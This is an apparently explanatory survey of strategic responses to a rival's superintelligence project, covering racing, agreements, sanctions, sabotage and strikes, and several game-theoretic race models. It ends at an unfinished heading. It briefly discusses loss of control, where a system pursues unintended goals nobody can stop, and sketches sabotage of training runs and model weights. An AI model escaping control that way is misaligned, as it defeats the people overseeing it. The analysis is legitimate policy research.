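# How rival groups would respond to a competitor building a dangerous superintelligence

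## What can a group do when a rival is building a dangerous superintelligence?

A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but several companies are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks, and some researchers think superintelligence could follow soon after. Political scientists, economists and AI researchers have begun to ask how governments and companies would react if a competitor came close to building one, and whether expecting that reaction would change the competition. They draw on older work about arms races, preventive war and nuclear deterrence, and most treat the United States and China as the main competitors.

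Suppose a government is behind a rival state in developing superintelligence, or has no project of its own, and receives convincing evidence that the rival is more than 75% likely to be able to deploy one within two years. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, called this the "rival AI deployment problem" and identified three possible responses: accept the deployment, reach an agreement before it happens, or threaten coercive action to delay or deter it. A fourth option, which he doesn't list, is to race to finish first by developing as fast as possible and accepting less safety.

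Belfield deliberately simplified the case by assuming that a single system arrives in a sudden jump, that states run the projects, and that each state knows how far its rival has come. He thought gradual progress was more plausible, and in that case there may be no clear moment when a government has to choose. He also counted the start of the decisive training run as deployment, so the time to respond could run out before outsiders see any product.

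### Domination and loss of control

The right response depends on what makes the rival's system dangerous. Its builders may keep control of it and use it to dominate everyone else, or they may lose control, so that the system pursues goals they did not intend and nobody can stop it.

To dominate all their rivals, the builders need a large enough lead, called a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set two military conditions for such a lead. Capability must advance too fast for other states' own projects to keep up, and the system must be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to dominate. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), doubts that AGI could undermine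 deterrence. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks, and an attacker cannot test a disarming strike under real conditions. But Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same collection, points out that stability depends less on the facts about AGI than on what leaders believe about it. A government could attack because it mistakenly fears that its rival will gain a decisive advantage.

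If the builders stay in control of the superintelligence, how other groups respond depends greatly on who the builders are. An ally of the leading state may see no need to act. A rival can protect itself by building its own system in time, stealing the leader's, or getting the leader to agree to limits on its use. None of these options helps against a system that nobody controls. A hasty second project adds another chance of disaster, a stolen copy is as dangerous as the original, and the builder can't keep a promise about how the system will be used if it can't control the system.

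However, a loss of control would harm the leader along with everyone else, which gives the two sides a reason to talk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think joint safety research might succeed even where other cooperation fails, because it raises the chance that whoever deploys first knows how to do so safely (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The third risk in their title is war, which would come from the rivals' reactions rather than from the system itself.

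### Accepting, agreeing, racing, coercing

Acquiescence means letting the rival go ahead, perhaps after some attempt at persuasion. Small and middle-sized states may have no alternative. Great powers seldom take such a loss calmly, although Britain did accept losing its leading position to the United States in the twentieth century. A state that acquiesces can still prepare. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or restrict it. Mueller describes a possible Chinese version, in which a "fast follower" would let American companies reach AGI first, obtain the results by espionage and count on putting them to better use. Leaders with that plan would have little reason to attack the companies doing the work.

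Belfield's agreement before deployment had two clauses, one for each danger. The first bars anyone from deploying a system until it is provably aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its builders intend. The second settles in advance what the system's owner may use it for. He expected broad support for the first clause, but uses are harder to agree on. Few governments would object to medical research, but work in fundamental physics could lead to new weapons, and even a programme to prevent global catastrophes might require surveillance that states resent. The parties could pool their efforts in one international project or monitor each other's national projects by tracking chips, data centres and researchers. Either way, they would need verification, a way to check that rivals keep their word. They would also face the commitment problem, which is that a side that is growing stronger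 cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

A group can race to build superintelligence first without anyone's consent, and this option appeals to groups that think they can still win. Racing protects a group only against domination by its rival, and it reduces safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would solve the safety problem, because the United States could use part of the lead to work on safety when it mattered. Rendall and colleagues are sceptical, partly because Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not attack in the meantime.

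A government that wants to coerce a rival can start with sanctions. It can cut the rival's companies off from the banking system, block chip sales to them, or forbid its own cloud providers from serving them. Rich and determined states have endured such measures for years, so sanctions against a leading AI power would probably delay the project rather than end it.

Clandestine operations are the next step. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an escalation that starts with espionage to learn what to target. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), while hackers quietly degrade the training run so that the finished system performs worse than expected. The paper's precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used to damage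 Iran's uranium enrichment. If covert sabotage fails, a state can turn to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on the power plants that supply it.

The last step is a military strike, like Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Hendrycks and colleagues note that no current defence protects above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, though they think strikes would probably be unnecessary. Mueller adds that an attacker could threaten or kill researchers. He also stresses the importance of whether the victim can identify the attacker, because a threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. At every step, the attacker risks a larger conflict than it wanted.

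Any of these attacks on an unfinished superintelligence would be preventive, meaning that the attacker acts now because it expects the rival to be stronger later. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the rival is about to. Pre-emptive war may be lawful, but preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI do not always make this distinction. Katzke and Futerman, for example, write "preemptive" for strikes on data centres that are preventive in this sense.

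Governments can mix these responses. Eric Drexler's essay *Coercive Cooperation* proposes pressuring an adversary towards an outcome good for both sides instead of extracting concessions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a related possibility, in which the threat of sabotage alone leads countries to restrain their own projects, but says it is very uncertain whether such an arrangement would arise or last.

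### Who can do what

States have the most options, though some have more than others. The United States could impose the most powerful sanctions because it issues the world's main reserve currency and is home to the largest cloud companies. China could restrict trade. Few countries could bomb a great power's data centres, and the two countries leading AI development both have nuclear weapons. Weaker states might gain some leverage by acting together.

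A company can race its rival, give way to it, or press its government to act. OpenAI promised in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. Companies can't impose sanctions, and sabotage would be a crime, although Mueller mentions attacks between AI companies as a possibility. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that once companies are racing, only a national government could stop them peacefully, and that stopping a race between countries would take unprecedented international coordination.

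Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since outsiders would lose access to valuable markets.

### Two games

Game theory can show exactly how one side's best choice depends on the other's. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both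 lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe, including loss of control.

For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = ¼, two countries that hold back can each expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. A country that races alone expects ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 2 − c, or 8 − c, and its rival expects 4 − c. If both race, each expects 6 − c.

With a cost of 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Each cell lists country 1's payoff, then country 2's.

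| Prisoner's dilemma (c = 1) | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

A group that races gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival is cautious, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival also races. So both race, and both end up with less than if both had held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither group would gain by changing its own choice alone.

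If the cost rises to 4 and everything else stays the same, the contest becomes a trust game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but who may each be tempted to chase a hare.

| Trust game (c = 4) | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
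|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable. Breaking away from mutual restraint would lower a country's payoff from 6 to 4, and stopping alone during a race would lower it from 2 to 0. One game becomes the other when c equals (½ − x)(A − B), the extra benefit a country can expect from racing alone before counting the cost. With these numbers, that threshold is 2.

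Katzke and Futerman hold that a race to superintelligence is a trust game, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* agrees when the chance of catastrophe, c, is high enough. Those who see a prisoner's dilemma disagree largely about the size of c, which nobody can measure. Abraham and colleagues' model also assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and information and that neither can attack the other. It therefore leaves out a country that has fallen too far behind to catch up and so has the most to gain from sabotage.

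Two governments that want only safety can still end up racing. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), traced this to the lack of an authority above states that could enforce their promises. In a security dilemma, what one side does to be safer makes the other side less safe. A government may build up its AI programme only to avoid being caught off guard, but other governments cannot be sure of that and have to allow for a bid for dominance. Jervis concluded that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, when exploiting others brings little gain, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

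### What a prediction can be

On this account, how a group responds to a rival depends on what its leaders believe. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction will probably let the rival proceed. Leaders who fear domination have reason to race if they think they can catch up, or to attack if they think they can't but that sabotage would work. Leaders who fear loss of control most, and can check what the rival is doing, have reason to bargain. Even knowing these beliefs, we could not predict a group's response with certainty or say when it would come. In a trust game, even complete knowledge of the payoffs would not be enough to predict the outcome, because restraint and racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side thinks the other will do.

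The leader also acts on predictions of this kind. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the American government is about to develop a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. Officials believe that if the United States holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and they consider Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. They build because the 10% risk is smaller than the 20% risk. If they had put the chance of China building one at 5%, the same calculation would have favoured waiting.

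A leader that fears attack may slow down to avoid provoking its rivals, or it may hide and fortify the project. Katzke and Futerman see a danger in secrecy whether or not it works, because rivals whose spies get in can keep pace by stealing the work, while rivals whose spies are kept out have more reason to use force. Expecting a race can also cause one. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

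## When does competition lead rivals to cut corners on safety?

The danger of a race to superintelligence depends on how much safety the racers give up for speed. Abraham and colleagues' game cannot show how much they give up, because it allows only two speeds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose its safety level on a continuous scale, and several later models build on theirs.

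### How much safety a leader can afford

Each team in the model has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the system first. The probability that the system works as intended equals the winner's s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels, and otherwise the system causes a disaster.

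A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible, but each precaution costs it speed and gives the laggard an opening. If the leader picks s, the laggard has two options. It can accept defeat and expect (1 − e)s, since the leader's system works with probability s and is then worth 1 − e to the laggard. Or it can overtake, which means cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and expect just under s − Δ. Accepting defeat is at least as good when

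(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues don't show the steps behind this result, but they give the same reason, that at that level winning would not be worth the extra risk to the laggard.

A lead of 0.2 equals the speed a team gains by lowering its safety from, say, 0.6 to 0.4. With that lead and enmity of 0.5, the leader can set its safety as high as 0.4 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. At that level, the laggard expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it accepts defeat or overtakes. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard would expect 0.25 from accepting defeat and almost 0.3 from overtaking, so it would overtake. The same lead allows a safety level of only 0.2 if enmity is 1, for a risk of 80%, and 0.8 if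 enmity is 0.25, for a risk of 20%.

The paper assumes that all teams have the same level of enmity, but in this derivation only the laggard's matters. A leader could therefore make its own project safer by persuading the laggard that losing would be bearable. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The commitment problem makes this difficult, because the laggard has to believe promises that the leader could break after winning.

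These percentages are useful for showing whether more enmity or a larger lead raises or lowers the risk. They are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure enmity or a lead on the model's scale.

### More teams and more information

To find the average risk before anyone knows who will lead, the paper draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, talent and resources mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to 0, skimping decides the race, and the only stable outcome is for every team to take no precautions.

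The paper then compares three states of knowledge. In the first, teams do not know even their own capability, which the authors thought was close to the real situation in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows everyone's. The paper's formulas give these disaster risks for three example races:

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
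|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race is safest when the teams know nothing about where they stand. A team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind also cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race, but it knows that doing so would make a win more dangerous.

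Learning a rival's position can raise the risk further. A strong team that knows only its own strength can be careful, because it will probably win anyway. A weak team may be reckless, but it wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes unlikely as μ grows. If capabilities are public, however, two strong teams may discover that they are almost level, and then both cut corners. But public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little, as the second row of the table shows. The claim in the paper's abstract that information increases the danger is therefore too broad.

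Adding teams raises the risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows every team's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk at low μ but can lower it at high μ, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting them up would help only in unusual conditions.

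### When the leader can lose by bad luck

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, since real research involves it. A parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably the higher score wins. With two states and a score lead of 0.2, the state in front has a 55% chance of winning if m = 1 and an 88% chance if m = 10. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, which confirms the derivation above by a different method.

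A race between two states is usually more dangerous when a small gain in speed can decide the winner, because both states then want to sacrifice safety for speed. Neither wants to do so when the gain would hardly change its odds of winning.

Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close compete harder. In a simulation with strong enmity (0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and less risky below that. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development and high near the end. If so, publishing capabilities would reduce the risk at first and increase it later, but a government deciding how much to reveal may not know which stage it is in.

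The race to build the atomic bomb is one example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent far more on speed relative to safety. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, so the effects of decisiveness and enmity can't be separated in this case.

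In both models, the states choose only once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states would deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the state that is behind is not far behind, it gambles on deploying early, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

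In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead makes the race safer because the leader can always be more cautious. But if states can choose when to deploy, a moderate lead over a hostile rival may be more dangerous than a tie, because the trailing state's best chance may be to deploy a system it does not understand. In these models, greater hostility never makes the race safer.

The same work found that if states are avoiding the riskiest version of a technology, safety research that makes it somewhat safer may persuade them to use it. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel part of the benefit of the research or even outweigh it.

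### A race over many rounds

Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about speed with different mathematics. In their one-shot game, both countries race when the extra benefit of racing alone, (½ − x)(A − B), is greater than c, the shared harm from catastrophe. This includes harm from loss of control, misuse of the system and conflict between great powers.

Whether countries race also depends on x, a cautious country's chance of beating a racing rival. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for finishing first (A) and 2 for finishing second (B), and c = 1, both countries race if x is ¼. If x is 0.4, because speed makes less difference to who wins, the extra benefit of racing falls from 2 to 0.8. That is less than c, so mutual restraint becomes stable too, even though neither country has become more worried about catastrophe or more trusting.

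The report also includes a version of the game in which countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI and play again. Each country's interim return is C if both hold back and D if both race. If only one races, it receives F and the other receives E. When AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game and the game ends.

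For example, suppose that A = 10, B = 2, x = ¼ and c = 1, as before, and that C = 1, D = ½, E = 0 and F = 2. If p = 0.9, the countries can expect nine rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. If both hold back throughout, each can expect 15 (9 from the interim rounds and 6 from AGI). If each country had to fix its policy at the start, one that raced against a patient rival could expect 25 (18 plus 7). Both would race, and each could expect only 9.5.

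Restraint becomes possible once each country can respond to what the other did. Under a rule called a grim trigger, both hold back until one of them races, and after that both race for good. A country that breaks the rule gains an advantage for one round and then faces a racing rival. It can expect 11.05 in total, which is less than the 15 it would get by keeping the rule. In general, the grim trigger sustains restraint when

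c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) > (1 − p)(½ − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side contains the loss from catastrophe and the future returns that a group would give up by cheating. The right side is what the group gains in the round when it cheats.

If p falls to 0.5, the countries expect only one interim round. Holding back is then worth 7 and cheating is worth 7.25, so the countries stop holding back, although nothing else has changed. In the model, restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI seems distant and hardest when both sides think it is near. This might be too optimistic, since the model keeps p constant. If both countries knew which round would be the last, both would race in it. Because they would race in the last round anyway, neither could credibly threaten to punish cheating in the round before, so they would race in that round too, and so on back to the first round.

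The grim trigger also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a study by Fudenberg and Koh of two firms that share a risk of disaster, in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The earlier result that ignorance is safest applies to a single choice, where information about a rival can start a scramble. Over many rounds, rivals need information to enforce restraint. Rivals that have no agreement and expect none may therefore be safer not knowing who is ahead, but those trying to keep an agreement need to see what the other side is doing.

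Even in the one-shot game, a country's choice may affect its rival's. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to treating racing as the best choice whatever the opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In the one-shot game with c = 1, a country that expected its rival to copy it exactly would expect 6 if it held back and 5 if it raced, so it would hold back. The objection is weaker if the rival can't see the decision early enough to copy it, or would have raced anyway.

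### More than one winner

All the results so far assume an advantage to finishing first. If the second country can easily copy the first, B may be close to A, leaving little to gain from accelerating. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second-mover advantage would change their game. Their formulas imply that if B were larger than A, holding back would be better whatever the rival did.

Companies can also profit long before anyone wins the race. In *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers split the AI market each round in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that a developer has ignored safety and stop using its products. Suppose two companies share a market worth 10 per round, precautions cost each company 1, and a company that skips them develops 1.5 times as fast. If both take precautions,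 each earns 4. If only one skips them, it earns 6 if it goes undetected and nothing if it is caught. Skipping precautions is therefore less profitable on average once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three.

That calculation leaves out the prize for finishing the race, which could outweigh many rounds of lost sales. Customers also punish only the failings they discover, and builders may later lose control of a system that seems to work well. Market discipline probably does more to make current products safe than to reduce the main risk from superintelligence.

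Models of competition also differ in who suffers when something goes wrong. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the Armstrong model for companies and notes that a disaster in that model affects all competitors equally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a disaster wipes out a reckless developer's gains but does not reduce those of a cautious rival. When the two players choose between always being safe and never being safe, mutual recklessness is the only stable outcome until the maximum risk of disaster reaches about 52%. Between there and about 92%, mutual caution is also stable, and above that it is the only stable outcome. The exact figures depend on a very large reward for winning, but they show that a developer may accept a high risk of ruining itself even when its rival would escape.

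The losing side can also cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests add to the danger in their model, both sides took fewer precautions, because each bears the full delay from its own caution but controls a smaller share of the total risk. If several laboratories run hazardous experiments, the danger is therefore greater than in models where only the winner can cause a disaster.

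### Companies that choose for themselves

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their countries' companies develop AI. If companies decide instead, the game can change even when the harm from a catastrophe stays the same. Suppose c, a country's loss from a catastrophe, is 4, which puts its government and the rival government in a trust game where both could hold back. A company that counted only a quarter of that loss as its own would act as if c were 1. If it valued winning as much as its government did, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race.

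The basic prediction still holds for companies: they cut corners when they gain more from speed than they lose by it. But we can no longer infer that two countries will hold back because their governments are worried. The governments would first have to restrain their own companies, which may be harder when there are many companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

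Companies may also find a way to slow down without a government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines the call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. It models two firms that each choose how fast to develop capabilities, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate below that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the safety threshold, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits.

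In the model, two evenly matched firms both pause if they are slightly above the threshold, but race if they are far above it. The model assumes that each further step beyond the threshold adds no more risk than the one before, so firms already far above it may see little benefit in stopping. If real companies behave this way, an agreement to slow down is much more likely to work early than late. Faster safety research would not be enough to prevent a race, because when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

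### Disagreement about the danger

The least realistic assumption may be that both sides see the same risk. Rendall and colleagues expect even actors trying to behave responsibly to disagree about what is safe. In Abraham and colleagues' game, one optimist is enough to start a race. Suppose one government rates the harm from a catastrophe at 1 and the other rates it at 4, with the remaining numbers unchanged. The first government will race whatever the second does. The second would prefer that both hold back, but against a racing rival it expects a payoff of 2 from racing and 0 from holding back, so it races too.

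Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they let states differ in how concerned they are about a disaster. They assume that democracies are more concerned than autocracies, and in their model a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. That assumption is open to doubt, since they base it on how democracies treat casualties in war. But the result requires only a difference in concern, whatever its cause. It means that predicting how safely a government will develop AI requires knowing who its rival is as well as how cautious the government is.

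The worried government races because holding back would no longer protect it. Abraham and colleagues set the same cost of catastrophe whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second racer adds no danger. If the worried government believed a second racer added more than 2 to that cost, it would hold back even while its rival raced. Researchers disagree about whether the prospect of shared ruin can stop a race altogether. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared loss cancels out of the decision to race, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

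## Does the race stop if losing control would ruin every side?

Losing control of a superintelligence would ruin the laggard along with the leader. Katzke and Futerman argue that this shared risk is reason enough for both to slow down, provided each trusts the other to hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that it isn't, because a government that waits can still be ruined by its rival's system. The two arguments use much the same arithmetic and differ mainly in their assumptions about what the rival will do.

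### Why the danger grows with the prize

The usual reason for racing is that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes this should also expect a serious danger of losing control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The rapid progress needed for such a lead would also leave little time to develop new methods of control, and racing would leave even less. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

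Even a superintelligence that obeyed its builders could harm their country. The few people controlling it would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. Winning the race would therefore be worth less to the country, though perhaps not to the leaders who would hold that power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that neither builds the system. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. It should therefore hold back if p is at least 1/9, or about 11%. This is why they think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

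The result depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to do the same. If it were worth less than 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman say that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make both states prefer restraint. That seems too strong, since a small chance of disaster might not outweigh a very large prize.

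### When each side would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a loss of control must be before pausing is a better choice than racing. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses stops only temporarily, to make its system completely safe, so it may still be the first to build a superintelligence. If a racing state builds it first, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe.

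The choice then depends on four quantities. The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing. The cost of losing control, C, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. The paper describes technological uncertainty, σ, as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its formulas one side always wins, and σ determines how much luck affects which one.

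Suppose two states are equally capable, a safe win is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone has an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of losing control, which is worth −C, so it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. A state will therefore pause when its rival does only if 0.5 is at least 0.85 − 0.15C, so C must be about 2.3 or more.

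If the rival races, a state that pauses is certain to lose and still faces the 15% risk, so it expects −0.15C. If the state races too, it expects 0.425 − 0.15C, which is better by 0.425 however large C is. The states are therefore in a trust game when C is above 2.3.

Luck makes unilateral restraint more useful. If σ is 0.1, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable racer, and its win would be safe. Its restraint therefore cuts the total risk from 15% to about 12%. If C is above 8.9, that is enough for it to pause even while its rival races. The model's formulas give these outcomes when σ is 0.1 and the loser gets nothing:

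| Cost of losing control (C) | Equally capable states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Trust game | Only the laggard races |
| 5 | Trust game | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The leader in the last column wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. If C is 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard takes the risk of racing, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If C is 5, the laggard pauses too.

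Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the value of C at which equally capable states can sustain a mutual pause from 1.6 to about 0.8.

These thresholds apply better to a temporary pause than to a permanent ban. Each state expects 0.5 from a mutual pause because it could still win safely later. In the simplified case, a government that valued a permanent ban at 0.2 instead would keep to it only if C were at least 4.3.

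### Why waiting may buy no protection

Real options theory is about when to make an irreversible investment. Waiting is valuable because the investor may learn something that prevents a mistake, and the worse the mistake would be, the more waiting is worth. A rival reduces this value because it may take the prize first. But in an ordinary technology race, a company that waits at least avoids the losses if its rival's gamble fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers a race in which an unsafe AGI ruins both the side that deployed it and the side that waited.

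Suppose two sides can each build a system that is safe with probability π and costs I to build and deploy. If the system is safe, it is worth V to the side that deploys it first and nothing to the other. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe that does D in harm to each side. The side that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. Both face the same expected harm from catastrophe, so deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

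Suppose π = 0.8, I = 4 and D = 20. Deploying first is better than coming second once V exceeds 5. At V = 8, the first side expects −1.6 and the second expects −4. A developer without a rival would wait until V reached 10, where the expected gain covers both the investment and the expected harm to itself. The paper calls the range between 5 and 10 the "suicide region". If D doubles to 40, the bottom of the range stays at 5 and the top rises to 15, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

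A social planner, who wants the best total outcome for both sides, would wait even longer, until V reached 15 in the original example. Even a developer without a rival deploys too early by that standard, because it counts only its own ruin and not the other side's.

The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire survives as long as its rival does the same, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. But the comparison depends on what the rival does. The −4 in the example is what a side expects if its rival deploys now. If neither deploys, each gets 0, which is better than the −1.6 from deploying first. So at V = 8, a side that expects its rival to wait will wait too, which makes this a trust game. A side gains by deploying while the other waits only if V is above 10.

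The paper leaves calculating the value of waiting to future research. It treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way, whereas the countries in Abraham and colleagues' game choose before the race begins. If the rival won't stop, the paper is right that the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't deter a racer, and the simplified pause-or-race case gives the same answer. But this doesn't show that two rivals couldn't stop together.

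### Changing the rewards

Since a larger shared catastrophe doesn't deter the players in this model, the paper considers costs and rewards that would. One option is liability, where a regulator could require a developer to put a large sum in escrow or into a catastrophe bond before deployment, and keep the money if the developer deployed without independent safety certification. Only the side that deploys can lose this money, so the liability affects its decision. The liability must be 2D, or 40 in the example, to make that side wait as long as the social planner would.

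The paper acknowledges that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still delay deployment. It is inconsistent about when the developer pays. In its formula, the developer pays only if the system fails, but in its text, the developer forfeits the deposit for any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 8 would have the same effect as a liability of 40 owed only on failure. Liability could work for companies, but states have no regulator above them to collect it.

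Another remedy is to share the prize. If the side that came second received a third of the system's value, neither side in the example would gain by deploying first until V reached 15, the planner's threshold. With equal shares, being first would bring no advantage. The paper suggests a windfall clause, which would commit the winner to redistribute its gains. The clause faces the commitment problem, because a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could keep everything.

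In the paper's analysis, verification can either delay or hasten deployment. If monitoring shows that a rival can't deploy for a long time, the leader no longer has to fear coming second and can wait until deployment is worth the risk. Near the end of the race, however, a laggard that learns through monitoring that it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

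### Does one side's restraint lower the risk?

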